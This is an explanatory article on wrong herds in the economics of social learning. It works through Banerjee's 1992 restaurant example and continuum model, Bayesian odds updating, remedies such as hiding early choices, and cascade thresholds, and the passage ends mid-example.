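# Wrong herds in sequential social learning

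## What is a wrong herd?

A wrong herd is an outcome in the economic theory of social learning, which studies how people form beliefs by watching one another. It occurs when a population settles on the worse option even though its members together have enough information to identify the better one. This happens although each person makes the best choice she can with what she knows, because she can learn so little from an earlier choice.

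In the standard setting, people choose one after another in a fixed order. An unknown fact about the world, called the state, determines which option is best. Each person receives a private signal, a clue about the state that only she sees and that may mislead her. Given the state, each person's signal is independent of everyone else's. Before choosing, she sees what everyone ahead of her chose, but not their signals. She chooses once, and her payoff depends only on her own choice and the state, so she gains nothing from conformity itself. Everyone reasons correctly about probabilities and knows that the others do too.

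If people could see each other's signals, late choosers would almost all choose well, because many independent signals, each right a little more often than wrong, add up to near-certainty. But a choice between two options shows only roughly what the chooser knew, and it may look the same whether she relied on her signal or set it aside.

### The restaurant example

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) introduces the problem with a story credited to an anonymous referee. Two restaurants, A and B, stand side by side, and a hundred people arrive one at a time. Everyone knows beforehand that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one and B a 49 percent chance. Each person also has a signal favouring one of them, and all the signals are of equal quality. Each signal must be right more than 51 percent of the time for a single signal for B to outweigh the slight initial lean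 towards A. In the story, 99 of the hundred signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A is first in line.

She goes to A, since the prior odds and her signal agree.

The second person has a signal for B. She sees the first person walk into A and infers that the first signal favoured A, because a signal for B would have sent that person to B. The two signals are of equal quality, so they cancel. That leaves the prior odds of 51 to 49 in favour of A, so she goes to A. She would also have gone to A if her own signal had favoured it.

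The third person sees two people in A, but she knows that the second would have chosen A with either signal, so only the first choice tells her anything. She is therefore in the same position as the second person, with one inferred signal for A, one of her own for B, and the prior odds to break the tie. She chooses A, and so does everyone after her. The hundredth person sees 99 people in A and correctly counts them as one signal's worth of evidence.

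Banerjee traces the wrong herd to the second person's choice. If she had followed her own signal, the third person would have seen one person in each restaurant, inferred one signal each way, and followed her own signal for B. Everyone after her would also have gone to B. By joining the first person at A, the second person hides her signal from the 98 people still to come. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality, and the second person has no reason to take it into account. Given what she knows, A is the better bet by 51 percent to 49, so following her own signal would have lowered her chance of a good dinner by two percentage points. Her choice instead leads the other 98 people to A, although the pooled signals favor B.

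Much also depends on the order of arrival. If the person with the only A signal arrives second, she eats at A alone and the other 99 go to B. If she arrives third or later, all 100 go to B, including her.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The diners are applying Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The new odds of one state against the other are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is the probability of that evidence in the first state divided by its probability in the second.

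Let H be the state in which B is better and L the state in which A is better, and suppose H is true. Let l be the odds of L against H. Before anyone has chosen, l is 51/49, or about 1.04. Suppose signals are right 60 percent of the time. A signal for A then has probability 0.6 in state L and 0.4 in state H, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. A signal for B multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The second diner infers a signal for A and has her own signal for B, so she multiplies 1.04 by 1.5 and then by two-thirds, which gives 1.04 again. The odds are above 1, so she goes to A.

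Each person combines a public belief with a private one. The public belief, q, is the probability of H given the history of choices but no private signal. It determines the public likelihood ratio, l = (1 - q)/q. The private belief, p, is the probability of H given only her own signal and an even prior. Here p is 0.6 after a signal for B and 0.4 after a signal for A. She multiplies the corresponding odds, so her own odds of L against H are l × (1 - p)/p.

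Choices move the public belief by the same rule. In the form that Wang (2021), in *Fragility of Confounded Learning*, gives it, with the symbols changed, the new public odds after the nth person takes action a are

l(n+1) = l(n) × Pr(a | L, l(n)) / Pr(a | H, l(n)).

The first diner chooses A with probability 0.6 in state L and 0.4 in state H, so her choice raises l from 1.04 to 1.56 and lowers q from 0.49 to 0.39. The second diner chooses A with probability 1 in either state, so the likelihood ratio of her choice is 1 and l does not change. The same holds for everyone after her. The public belief therefore stays at 0.39 permanently, with 61 percent on the false state, L.

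The split of 99 signals to one makes the story vivid, but a wrong herd needs nothing so freakish. Keep the 60 percent signals and let B be better. With probability 0.4 the first diner draws a misleading signal, and everyone ends up at A. Otherwise she goes to B and l falls to 0.69, which still leaves the second diner following her own signal. If that signal also favours B, l falls to 0.46 and everyone after her goes to B whatever their signals. If it favours A, the two choices cancel and the third diner starts afresh. So the chance w of a wrong herd satisfies

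w = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 × w,

which gives w of about 0.53. When A is the better restaurant, similar steps give about 0.21. Weighting the two by the prior, a late diner goes to the worse restaurant about 37 percent of the time. Someone who watched nobody and followed her own signal would do so 40 percent of the time, so the whole visible history has bought her very little.

### Herds, cascades and wrong herds

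A herd forms when, from some point on, everyone takes the same action. In a cascade, people act the same way whatever their private signals are, so their actions reveal nothing about those signals. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, stress that a cascade, unlike a herd, depends on what people would have done under every possible signal, not only on what they did. In the restaurant example, the cascade starts with the second diner and produces the herd. When signals vary in strength, though, a herd can form without a cascade if, at each step, a strong enough signal would have led the person to choose differently, but nobody received one. Smith and Sørensen (2018), in the reference article *Observational Learning*, treat cascades as the rare case and herds as what needs explaining.

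In a wrong herd, everyone settles on an action that is not best in the true state, and the long-run public belief puts enough weight on the false state to keep them there. Wang characterises Banerjee's wrong herd by this belief. How much weight is enough depends on the signals people hold, and it can be quite modest, as the 61 percent at the restaurants shows. A diner with a signal for B that was right 90 percent of the time would choose B despite the crowd in A, because she would put the odds of L at about 0.17. The public belief does not have to reach certainty of the false state, and *Observational Learning* proves that in the standard model it does so with probability zero.

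The definition needs both parts. A run of identical mistakes may be only a temporary herd that a later dissenter ends, and a public belief that leans towards the false state may still converge to the truth.

A wrong herd, in which everyone settles on an action that is not the best one in the true state, is easy for an outside observer to confuse with other outcomes. One is a right herd, in which everyone settles on the best action, perhaps on evidence just as weak. Learning can also stop while the public belief supports neither state strongly, with people taking, say, a safe middle option whatever their signals. Or learning can be slow, so that mistaken choices persist for a long time even though the public belief is moving toward the truth. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) identified another outcome, confounded learning, in which people keep using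 their private signals but what others observe is equally likely in every state and so teaches them nothing.

### Conformity with other causes

Banerjee's paper appeared in August 1992. That October, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) published the same basic result, reached independently, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They coined the term "informational cascade", which means much the same as Banerjee's "herding". One of their examples is a referee who learns that two other journals have already rejected a paper. The referee then has good reason to lean towards rejection, so a good paper may never be published.

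They contrast this mechanism with older explanations of why people behave alike: a society may punish deviants, people may simply like to conform, or an option may be worth more when others take it too, as with the side of the road one drives on. Devenow and Welch (1996), who review herding in financial markets, place bank runs in this last group. In all these cases people would have a reason to conform even if they knew the state. Drivers who learned that the other side of the road was slightly safer would still keep to the side that everyone else uses, whereas diners who learned that B was better would go to B.

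The mechanisms also respond differently to small amounts of news. A bandwagon that rests on sanctions or shared standards becomes more robust the longer it lasts, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out. An informational cascade does not. After ninety people have gone to A, the public odds are still 1.56, the same as after the first diner's choice. If a newspaper then prints a review favouring B that is no more reliable than one person's signal, the odds drop to 1.04. That is enough to end the cascade, because the next diner with a signal for B will go to B.

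Reputational herding is harder to separate. Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) had already shown that managers may copy each other's investments and ignore substantive private information because they worry about how the labour market rates them. Banerjee stresses that this explanation rests on a distorted incentive, because the manager is paid for convincing somebody that she is right. The choosers in his own model keep the whole return on their choices and still herd. He also notes that two managers are enough for reputational herding, whereas in his model two people on their own do as well as the setting allows.

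The distinction is less sharp than that contrast suggests. Scharfstein and Stein argued that managers copy for the sake of reputation only if better managers have more closely correlated signals. In a comment on that paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this correlation is unnecessary, except in degenerate cases. *Observational Learning* further concludes that, without the correlation, the same mechanism drives herding in both models. If so, the two kinds of chooser draw similar inferences from the people ahead of them and differ mainly in whether they want the better option or a reputation for good judgement.

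Outside the models, these causes usually occur together. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that most applications combine information, rewards and punishments, and payoffs that depend on other people's choices. A crowd at one restaurant is therefore weak evidence of a wrong herd, even when the food is bad. One would also need to know what the diners believed and whether they would have left if they had learned what the others knew.

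## How does a wrong herd form in Banerjee's 1992 model?

Banerjee uses the restaurant example only to introduce the problem. The model in the rest of the paper has a continuum of options instead of two, and some people have no signal. He concedes that this model is less natural, but it is easier to solve in general because the same decision rule holds whatever the quality of the signals. A wrong herd in this model starts when a person with no signal copies somebody, rather than when a person with a signal sets it aside, as in the restaurant example.

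### The set-up

The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. One of them, i*, yields a payoff of z to everyone who chooses it, and the others yield nothing. The state is the location of i*, and every location is initially equally likely. People choose in turn and see every earlier choice, as in the restaurant example.

Each person receives a signal with probability α. With probability β the signal is i* itself, and otherwise it is a number drawn at random from the whole range, which gives no information about i*. A person who receives a signal cannot tell whether it is i* or a random draw, and the people after her cannot tell whether she received one.

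Because the options form a continuum, two false signals have zero probability of matching, so if two people receive the same number, both are right. A choice close to the right number earns no more than one far from it, so someone torn between the crowd's number and her own gains nothing by choosing a number in between. Bikhchandani and colleagues say this is why wrong cascades occur in the model even though people have infinitely many options.

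### The first three choosers

The first person follows her signal if she has one. If she has none, all numbers are equally good to her, and under Banerjee's Assumption A she chooses 0. There is zero probability that i* is exactly 0, so her choice of 0 shows everyone that she has no signal.

If the second person has no signal, she copies the first. If she has a signal and the first person chose 0, she follows her signal. If the first person chose another number and her signal disagrees with it, the two signals are equally likely to be right. She is therefore indifferent, and under Assumption B she follows her own signal.

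If both people ahead of the third person chose 0, she follows her signal, or also chooses 0 if she has none. If only one of them chose a number other than 0, she faces the same problem as the second person and solves it the same way. If they chose two different numbers other than 0, a signal of her own is as good as either of theirs, so she follows it. Without a signal, she is indifferent between the two numbers, and under Assumption C she chooses the higher one. This arbitrary-looking rule affects what later people can infer.

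That leaves the case in which the first two people have both chosen the same number x, other than 0, and the third person has a signal for a different number, y. Banerjee's Lemma 1 shows that she should give up her signal and join them. Suppose first that x is right. Then the first person's signal was true and the third person's is false, and the second person either had no signal or had a signal for x. The probability of that last part is 1 - α + αβ. Now suppose that y is right. Then the first signal was false and the third is true, and the second person had no signal, since any signal would have taken her somewhere else. The probability of that is 1 - α. Both cases contain one true signal and one false one, so those terms cancel, and the odds of x against y are

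(1 - α + αβ) / (1 - α) = 1 + αβ/(1 - α).

This is above 1 for every α and β strictly between 0 and 1. The first person certainly had a signal, and it is as reliable as the third person's. The second person's choice adds a little support because she may have had a signal that matched the first person's.

The evidence for x over y can be slight. With α = β = 1/2, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in favor of x. Allowing for the possibility that both signals are false, the third person gives x a probability of 3/7, y a probability of 2/7, and all other options together 2/7. Although she thinks x is more likely wrong than right, she chooses it because every other option is less likely to be right.

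### The rule for everyone else

The same reasoning carries over to the rest of the line. Since nobody's payoff depends on what later people do, Banerjee can solve the game forwards, one person at a time, and under the three assumptions he finds a single equilibrium rule:

- A person with a signal follows it if someone has already chosen the number it names, or if no number other than 0 has attracted more than one person.
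- If neither condition holds, she joins the number that has attracted more than one person. If two numbers have, she joins the lower one.
- A person without a signal chooses 0 if everyone before her did. Otherwise she joins the highest number chosen so far, unless a lower one (other than 0) has attracted more than one person, in which case she joins that.

The preference for the lower number comes from Assumption C. As long as no lower number has a second supporter, people without signals copy only the highest number. The first person to join a lower number must therefore have a signal for it, and two matching signals prove that it is i*. A second supporter at the highest number doesn't prove this, because that person may have had no signal.

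The rule depends on how many people have chosen each number, not on the order of their choices. Banerjee points out that his results therefore hold even when people can see the size of each crowd but not who arrived first, which is closer to what a diner sees through a restaurant window.

### When a wrong herd reverses and when it lasts

Let i* be 0.62. The first person has a true signal and chooses 0.62. The second has a false signal and chooses 0.80. The third has no signal and chooses the higher number, 0.80, which now has two supporters. A fourth person with a signal for 0.15 also chooses 0.80, as does anyone without a signal. This herd on a wrong number lasts until someone arrives with a signal for 0.62, sees that the first person chose it, and knows that both of them must be right. She chooses 0.62, and everyone after her sees that the lower number has a second supporter and chooses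 it too. Each newcomer has a true signal with probability αβ, so with α = β = 1/2 the wait averages four people.

A wrong herd can form if the first two signals are different. Suppose the first person has a false signal for 0.30, and the second has no signal and copies her. The third person has a true signal for 0.62, but nobody has chosen that number, so she weighs her own signal against one signal and a follower at 0.30. By Lemma 1, she chooses 0.30. The next person with a true signal is in the same position, and she cannot know that someone before her also had a signal for 0.62, because that person's choice did not reveal it. Everyone who follows also chooses 0.30, even though a quarter of later arrivals have the true signal when α = β = 1/2, and any two of them could identify the right answer by comparing signals.

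A herd on a wrong number is temporary if someone chose the right number before the herd formed. Otherwise it is permanent, because nobody introduces a new number once the herd exists.

### The chance that nobody finds the right option

A permanent wrong herd therefore requires every signal before the first follower to be false. In a large population someone eventually receives a signal, and anybody ahead of her is at 0. Her signal is false with probability 1 - β. Each person after her then does one of three things. With probability 1 - α she has no signal, copies somebody, and starts the herd. With probability α(1 - β) she has another false signal and adds another wrong number to the list. With probability αβ she has a true signal, and the right number is on the list for good. The probability that n further false signals arrive and then a follower is (1 - β) × [α(1 - β)]^n × (1 - α). Summing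 over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the chance w that nobody ever finds the right option:

w = (1 - α)(1 - β) / [1 - α(1 - β)].

With α = β = 1/2, this probability is 0.25/0.75, or one third. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.6, it is 0.04/0.64, or 1/16. It falls as either α or β rises, and it approaches 1 as β approaches 0. It approaches zero as α approaches 1, because a wrong herd can form only if the first follower has no signal. If everyone has a signal, people keep choosing new numbers until two of them match.

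Banerjee compares the herding equilibrium with a population in which nobody sees anyone else's choice. If that population is large enough, somebody is bound to choose the right option, i*, and a share αβ of the people will choose it. In the herding equilibrium, there is always a chance w that nobody discovers i*, however many people choose. This matters a great deal if the options are research projects and one success is enough.

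The average person, by contrast, does much better when people can see earlier choices. With α = β = 1/2, people who see nobody choose correctly a quarter of the time. In the herding equilibrium, someone far down the line chooses correctly two thirds of the time, because every herd ends up at i* unless all the early signals were false. The equilibrium looks poor only compared with what people could have learned by pooling their signals.

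### How confident a lasting herd is

The model also determines how strongly people believe in the number they have settled on. Suppose a herd has lasted on h, the highest number chosen. If a lower number that someone had already chosen were right, a person with a true signal would eventually have left the herd to choose it. As the herd continues without anyone doing so, belief in the lower numbers shrinks toward zero, so either h is right or nobody has chosen the right number.

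If h is right, the signal behind it was true, which has probability β, and the first follower either had no signal or had a matching one, which has probability 1 - α + αβ. If nobody has chosen the right number, the signal behind h was false, with probability 1 - β, and the follower had no signal, with probability 1 - α. Any other signals on the list were false in both cases and cancel. Everyone after the first follower chooses h with probability 1 in either case, so their choices carry no evidence. The long-run public belief in h is therefore

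β(1 - α + αβ) / [β(1 - α + αβ) + (1 - β)(1 - α)] = β(1 - α + αβ) / (1 - α + αβ²).

With α = β = 1/2, this belief is 0.6. When the herd forms on the first number anyone names, the belief rises from 0.5 after the first choice to 0.6 after the second and then stays there. Everyone keeps following the herd despite such a modest belief because the remaining 0.4 is spread over all the numbers nobody has chosen, so no single alternative is nearly as likely.

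The formula gives the same belief whether h is right or wrong, because people can't see any difference between the two cases. That belief must therefore equal the proportion of such herds that are right. Multiplying w by the odds in favour of h gives the probability that a population ends in a lasting herd on the highest number and that this number is right, which is exactly β. When no lasting herd forms on the highest number, someone's matching signal shows that a lower number is right.

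| Signals | Lasting herd on h, and h is right | Permanent wrong herd | Lower number proved right | Long-run belief in h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0.60 |
| α = 0.1, β = 0.6 | 60% | 37.5% | 2.5% | 0.62 |
| α = 0.9, β = 0.6 | 60% | 6% | 34% | 0.91 |

In the first row, 50 out of every 83 lasting herds on h are right, or 0.6 again. The last two rows have equally reliable signals and differ only in how many people receive one. When nine people in ten have a signal, a follower's own signal probably matched, so her choice is strong evidence. She is almost certainly copying when only one in ten has a signal, and the herd is then based on little more than the one signal behind h.

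### What society could do better

Banerjee shows that the herd externality makes the equilibrium inefficient by comparing it with another rule, D*. Under D*, people with signals follow them and people without signals pick a number that nobody has chosen, until someone repeats an earlier choice. Everyone after her then makes the same choice. Because people without signals don't copy before then, only someone with a matching signal can make the first repetition, so it reveals i*.

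The probability that at least two of the first n people have true signals is

1 - (1 - αβ)^n - nαβ(1 - αβ)^(n - 1).

With α = β = 1/2, this probability is 76 percent for ten people and 98 percent for twenty. It tends to 1 as n grows, so in a large population nearly everyone chooses correctly. The equilibrium does worse, because there is a probability w that nobody chooses correctly.

With α = β = 1/2, D* leads to fewer wrong choices on average than the equilibrium in any population of more than 18. Under D*, people choose wrongly only before the second true signal arrives. An average of six people do so, and that number does not grow with the population. In equilibrium, on average at least a third of the population chooses wrongly.

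Picking an option nobody has chosen is against the interests of someone without a signal, though, because she is certain to be wrong when she could have copied an earlier choice and had a fair chance of being right. Banerjee suggests paying everyone who chooses the right option equally and heavily punishing anyone who follows others to a wrong one. Nobody would then follow without being sure, and if the threat works, nobody is ever punished.

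A cruder remedy is to stop the first n people from seeing one another's choices. Those with signals follow them, those without choose at random, and any number that two of them share must be right. Everyone else then sees all these choices and picks the shared number. In a population of 100 with α = β = 1/2, hiding choices from the first 20 produces at least 83 correct choices on average, compared with at most 67 in equilibrium. Some of the first 20 do worse, because they could otherwise have copied someone. People would still agree to the restriction before knowing their place in line, and this is the only sense in which Banerjee claims it is an improvement.

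Sgroi (2000), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, calls people in this position guinea pigs and studies the strategy of making some people decide early, for a social planner and for a firm whose product may be good or bad. Fiore and Morone (2007), in *A Simple Note on Informational Cascades*, calculate the gain in a model with two options and signals that are right 75 percent of the time. In a line of 100 people, hiding earlier choices from the first ten raises the probability of a correct cascade from 0.81 to 0.97.

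A laboratory experiment also tested hiding the early choices, with ten students in each treatment and 20 paid rounds. The group earned 3.78 euros a round when the first four students could not see one another's choices, and 2.98 when everyone could see. Part of that gain was luck. The first student in line sees nobody's choice in either treatment, so hiding choices cannot help her, yet she earned an average of 0.43 euros with hiding and 0.23 without. The first student's signal happened to be right in 80 percent of the rounds with hiding and 45 percent without.

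People who ignore the crowd can be spread throughout the sequence, not just placed at the start. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) studied a two-option model in which the person at position t follows only her own signal with some probability, and later people cannot tell whether she did. If that probability shrinks in proportion to 1/t, wrong cascades eventually break, and the chance of a wrong choice also shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the fastest rate possible. Under their formula, if signals are right two thirds of the time, about 3.5 percent of people around position 1,000 rely on their own signals, and the error rate is a little over 1 percent. If the probability shrinks so fast that only finitely many people ever ignore the crowd, wrong cascades can again last for ever.

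Smith and Sørensen (2005), in *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, object that Banerjee's welfare argument considers only the long-run average payoff and so gives no weight to what people lose today. In their model, which has two states and a finite menu of actions, each person cares about those who choose later, but discounts their payoffs by how far in the future they choose. People then lean towards unpopular choices. They still herd, and when signals have limited strength, some of the herds are wrong. The published version, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, confirms that the best policy shrinks the range of beliefs at which learning stops but does not eliminate it.

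This weakens the claim that herding is wasteful in itself, though it weakens Banerjee's own example less. The 2005 paper attributes the remaining herds to the finite set of actions, since a few actions cannot convey everything a person knows. In Banerjee's model people can choose any number, and D* works by having them do so. How much of the harm is avoidable therefore depends on how much a choice can reveal.

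Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, set a stricter standard by requiring the expected number of wrong choices to be finite even in an endless line of people. D* meets this standard, with an average of six wrong choices in the example above. Hiding choices from a fixed number of people does not, because some chance of a permanent wrong herd remains. Brandl and colleagues study a different setting, in which signals can be arbitrarily strong. They find that when learning fails the standard on its own, controlling what people see cannot fix it, but rewards that depend on people's actions can. The planner must be ready to offer unlimited sums but can keep the amount she actually pays as small as she likes, much like Banerjee's unused punishment.

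### A larger prize for being first

People in the model have no reason to prefer an unpopular option, and Banerjee accepts that this may exaggerate herding. In academic research, for instance, the first person to reach a result gets most of the credit. He therefore considers a variant in which the first person to choose i* receives z1 and anyone who chooses it later receives a smaller amount, z2.

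The third person again sees two people at x and has a signal for y. If she follows her signal and it is right, she is the first to choose the right option and wins z1. With α = β = 1/2, her expected payoff is 2/7 of z1 if she follows her signal and 3/7 of z2 if she joins the others, so she joins them only if z2 is more than two thirds of z1. If z2 is lower, people with signals keep following them for longer, until the number of people at one option exceeds some threshold k*. In the original model k* is 1.

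People without signals still copy, since a random guess has no chance of winning even the large prize. But as long as people with signals act on them, each new follower is evidence for x, because a person with a contrary signal would have chosen another number. With α = β = 1/2, each follower multiplies the odds in favour of x by 1.5. If the first prize is ten times the size of the others and nobody has yet chosen any number but x, someone with a contrary signal will copy only once seven people have chosen x. By then the public belief in x is about 0.92 instead of 0.6. Wrong herds can still form, but they need much more misleading evidence.

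Banerjee thinks society cannot always cure herding by rewarding originality, as patents do. Patent protection varies a lot from case to case, and nobody has proposed a similar reward for the first diner to try a good restaurant. When an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it, people are rewarded for following others, which strengthens the herd.

Banerjee is more tentative about the case where people can wait, but the outcome can still be inefficient. Those without signals might be expected to let the others go first, which would remove the copying that starts a wrong herd. However, some of them may move before some people with signals, even when waiting does them little harm. He expects matters to get worse if people must spend money or effort to get signals, since they would rather rely on other people's.

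### How much the tie-breaking rules matter

Banerjee says that he chose his three assumptions to minimize herding. Assumption B, for example, has people follow their own signals when indifferent, which prevents wrong herds if everyone has a signal (α = 1). If the second person copied the first instead, the third would learn nothing from the second's choice, would also be indifferent, and could copy too. Everyone would then end up at the first person's number, which is wrong with probability 1 - β.

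Assumption A is a different matter. Allsopp and Hey (1999), in *Two Experiments to Test a Model of Herd Behaviour*, show that the whole decision rule depends on it. Suppose that a first person without a signal picks a number at random instead of going to 0. Nobody can then tell her guess from a signal. The probability that she names a wrong number rises from α(1 - β) to 1 - αβ, so the odds that the third person attaches to the shared number x, against her own y, become

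[1 + αβ/(1 - α)] × α(1 - β)/(1 - αβ).

With α = β = 1/2, the odds drop from 1.5 to 0.5, and she should follow her own signal. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.6, they drop only from 6.4 to 5, and she should still join the others. The best choice now depends on how common and how reliable signals are, and everyone who chooses later has to account for that. Allsopp and Hey conclude that no single rule then fits every position, and they leave solving that model to later work.

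In Allsopp and Hey's simulations of seven people in a line, with α = 1/4 and β = 3/4, wrong herds form in 30 percent of cases when people without signals choose 0 and in 62 percent when they may guess. Herds of either kind form in 94 and 99 percent of cases respectively, so guessing mostly replaces right herds with wrong ones. These figures do not describe fully rational play, because Allsopp and Hey had no solution for the game with guessing. People who realized that early choices might be guesses would trust them less.

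In Banerjee's equilibrium, if the first two people choose the same number other than 0, the herd is irreversible whether it is right or wrong. Morone and Samanidou (2008), in *A simple note on herd behaviour*, find that this depends on the assumptions about what people do when they are indifferent. Morone (2012), in *A simple model of herd behavior, a comment*, changes just one of these assumptions and finds that people's strategies then depend on α and β, and that a wrong herd may be reversed while a right one may not. An earlier version, Morone (2008), in *Simple model of herd behaviour, a comment*, adds that the overall probability of herding does not change dramatically. Banerjee's conclusion that wrong herds are permanent is therefore less secure than his conclusion that they tend to form.

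## How much belief in the false state does a wrong herd need?

Banerjee's herds can last with a public belief of only 0.6, and the crowd at restaurant A has one of 0.61. With two states and two actions, the public belief needed for a lasting wrong herd can be calculated exactly from the payoffs and the strongest signal anyone might receive. It does not depend on how many people have already joined.

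### The threshold

Suppose each person earns 1 if her action matches the state and 0 otherwise. She chooses L when she thinks L is more likely than H, so when her own odds, l × (1 - p)/p, are above 1. That is the same as l > p/(1 - p), and since l is (1 - q)/q, the condition comes down to

1 - q > p.

She chooses L when the public weight on L is greater than her private belief in H.

Let m be the strongest private belief in H that any signal can produce. Once the public weight on L reaches m (in odds, once l reaches m/(1 - m)), no signal gives anyone a reason to choose H, so no signal can break the herd on L. By the same argument, no signal can break a herd on H once q reaches the strongest private belief in L. These two ranges of public belief make up the cascade set. Between them, at least some signals still change what people do.

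A wrong herd needs a belief in the false state at least as high as the accuracy of the strongest signal anyone could have. If every signal is right 60 percent of the time, the herd needs a belief of 60 percent. The strongest signal sets the threshold even when it is rare. If one person in a thousand has a signal that is right 99 percent of the time, the belief must reach 99 percent before everyone would follow the herd whatever their signal, however poor the other signals are. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, no belief short of certainty is enough.

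Lopsided payoffs change the threshold. In an example from Smith and Sørensen, people choose between investing, which earns u in state H and loses 1 in state L, and staying out, which earns nothing. A person invests only if her odds of L against H are at most u, so a herd that stays out is secure once l reaches u × m/(1 - m). With u = 0.4 and m = 2/3, that threshold is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, or a weight of 44 percent on L, so everybody stays out even though public belief still favors H.

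### Why the odds cannot run away

Take H as the true state. The next person's action a multiplies l by Pr(a | L)/Pr(a | H), and it occurs with probability Pr(a | H). The expected value of the new odds is therefore

E[l(n+1) | l(n), H] = Σ Pr(a | H) × l(n) × Pr(a | L)/Pr(a | H) = l(n) × Σ Pr(a | L) = l(n).

The probabilities under H cancel and the probabilities under L add up to 1, so the expected next value of l always equals its present value, which makes l a martingale. When B is better, for example, the first diner raises l from 1.04 to 1.56 with probability 0.4 and lowers it to 0.69 with probability 0.6. The average is again 1.04, because a misleading choice is less likely but raises l by more than a correct one lowers it. Her choice still moves belief towards the truth on average, raising the expected value of q from 0.49 to 0.51.

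A martingale that cannot fall below zero converges to a finite limit with probability 1, and the average of that limit cannot exceed the starting value, l(0). Suppose the limit is at least T with probability x. Those cases alone contribute at least xT to the average, so xT is at most l(0), and

Pr(l ends at or above T | H) ≤ l(0)/T.

The probability of becoming certain of the false state is zero, because l would have to end above every T, however large. The proof assumes that people are correct Bayesians, since the cancellation fails if they misjudge how likely each action is in each state.

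With an even prior and a threshold of m/(1 - m), the bound also limits the probability of a wrong herd on L to (1 - m)/m. This limit is 67 percent when the strongest signals are right 60 percent of the time, 11 percent when they are right 90 percent of the time, and 1 percent when they are right 99 percent of the time.

If l can end at only two values, the martingale gives the exact probability. When B is better, the restaurant crowd ends with l at 1.56 in the wrong herd or at 0.46 in the right one. The average must be 1.04, so

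1.56w + 0.46(1 - w) = 1.04,

which gives w of about 0.53, as before, without following any diner's path.

### The binary-signal model

Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that states H and L are equally likely at the start and that each person's signal is correct with the same probability p. Adopting is best in state H and rejecting is best in state L. Anyone who is indifferent flips a coin, which affects how much a choice reveals about that person's signal.

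The first person follows her signal. The second does the same as the first if her signal agrees, and flips a coin if it doesn't. If both adopt, the third person knows that the first had a signal for H and that the second probably did. If her own signal favours L, her belief in H is (p + 1)/3, according to Ohio State University's lecture notes *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*. That is more than a half, so she adopts anyway and a cascade begins. If the first two people choose differently, their signals must have differed too. The signals cancel, and the third person is in the first person's position. This continues until one action is two ahead.

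Let H be true. The first two people both adopt with probability

p × [p + (1 - p)/2] = p(1 + p)/2,

and both reject with probability (1 - p)(2 - p)/2. Otherwise everything starts afresh. The chance that the eventual cascade is correct is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

p(p + 1) / [2(1 - p + p²)].

At p = 0.7, the probability of a correct cascade is 0.595/0.79, or about 0.753, and the probability of a wrong one is 0.247. Cascades usually start early. If none has begun, the next pair of people has only a 21 percent chance of not starting one, so the chance that there is still no cascade after ten people is about 0.04 percent.

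The same formula gives the public belief inside the cascade. By symmetry, two adoptions in state L are as likely as two rejections in state H, each with probability (1 - p)(2 - p)/2, so Bayes' rule with an even prior produces the same fraction. At p = 0.7, the public belief in a cascade is 0.753, although 0.7 would have been enough.

| Signal accuracy, and belief required | Belief in the cascade, and chance that it is right | Belief left after one contrary signal | Share of the possible gain |
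|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.533 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 0.753 | 0.567 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.857 | 0.600 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.940 | 0.633 | 40% |

People do better by watching others' choices than by acting alone. The last column gives this improvement as a share of the one they would get from seeing everyone's signals, which would eventually make them certain. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that this share never reaches a half and approaches zero as signals become very noisy.

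Small changes in how accurate people's signals are, or how accurate people think they are, can change the belief in a cascade. If the first person's signal is slightly more accurate than the rest, the second person defers to her and so does everyone else. With p = 0.7, the belief in the cascade is then barely above 0.7, and the cascade is wrong almost 30 percent of the time. The survey also considers a second person who slightly overrates her own signal, when everyone but her knows this. She follows her signal where she would otherwise have flipped a coin, so her choice reveals it. The chance of a correct cascade rises from 0.753 to 0.806.

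### Wrong herds are as frequent as the remaining doubt

Belief and frequency agree systematically in that model, and they also agree in Banerjee's lasting herds. Of all the herds on L that end with two thirds of the public weight on L, two thirds are right. Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk (2026), in *Moral Inversion*, call this Bayesian calibration. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, expresses it in terms of error. With two states and a payoff for matching the state, the gap between the limiting belief and certainty is the conditional probability that the herd's action is wrong.

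Calibration holds on average across both states, weighted by the prior, so it does not determine the chance of a wrong herd in either state alone. In the restaurant example, wrong herds are far more common when B is better than when A is. Still, 61 percent of all the crowds that form at A are right, which matches the 61 percent probability that people in those crowds assign to A being better.

A lasting herd that starts when the public belief in its choice is 60 percent is thus wrong four times in ten, regardless of its size. Wrong herds become rare only if people keep acting on contrary signals until the public belief is strong.

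### A herd that never becomes a cascade

In the binary model, a herd and a cascade begin together. Smith and Sørensen separate them with an example in which signals vary continuously in strength. Each signal is a number s between 0 and 1. In state H all numbers are equally likely, and in state L the density is 3/2 - s, so low numbers are more common. The private belief in H is 2/(5 - 2s), which ranges from 2/5 to 2/3. Here u = 1 in the investment example, which leads to the same choices as a payoff for matching the state. The prior is even, so l starts at 1.

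The strongest private belief in H is 2/3, so a herd on L is secure once l reaches 2. The strongest private belief in L is 3/5, so a herd on H is secure once l falls to 2/3. Between these edges, the public odds change as follows:

- after a choice of L, l becomes 3l/4 + 1/2;
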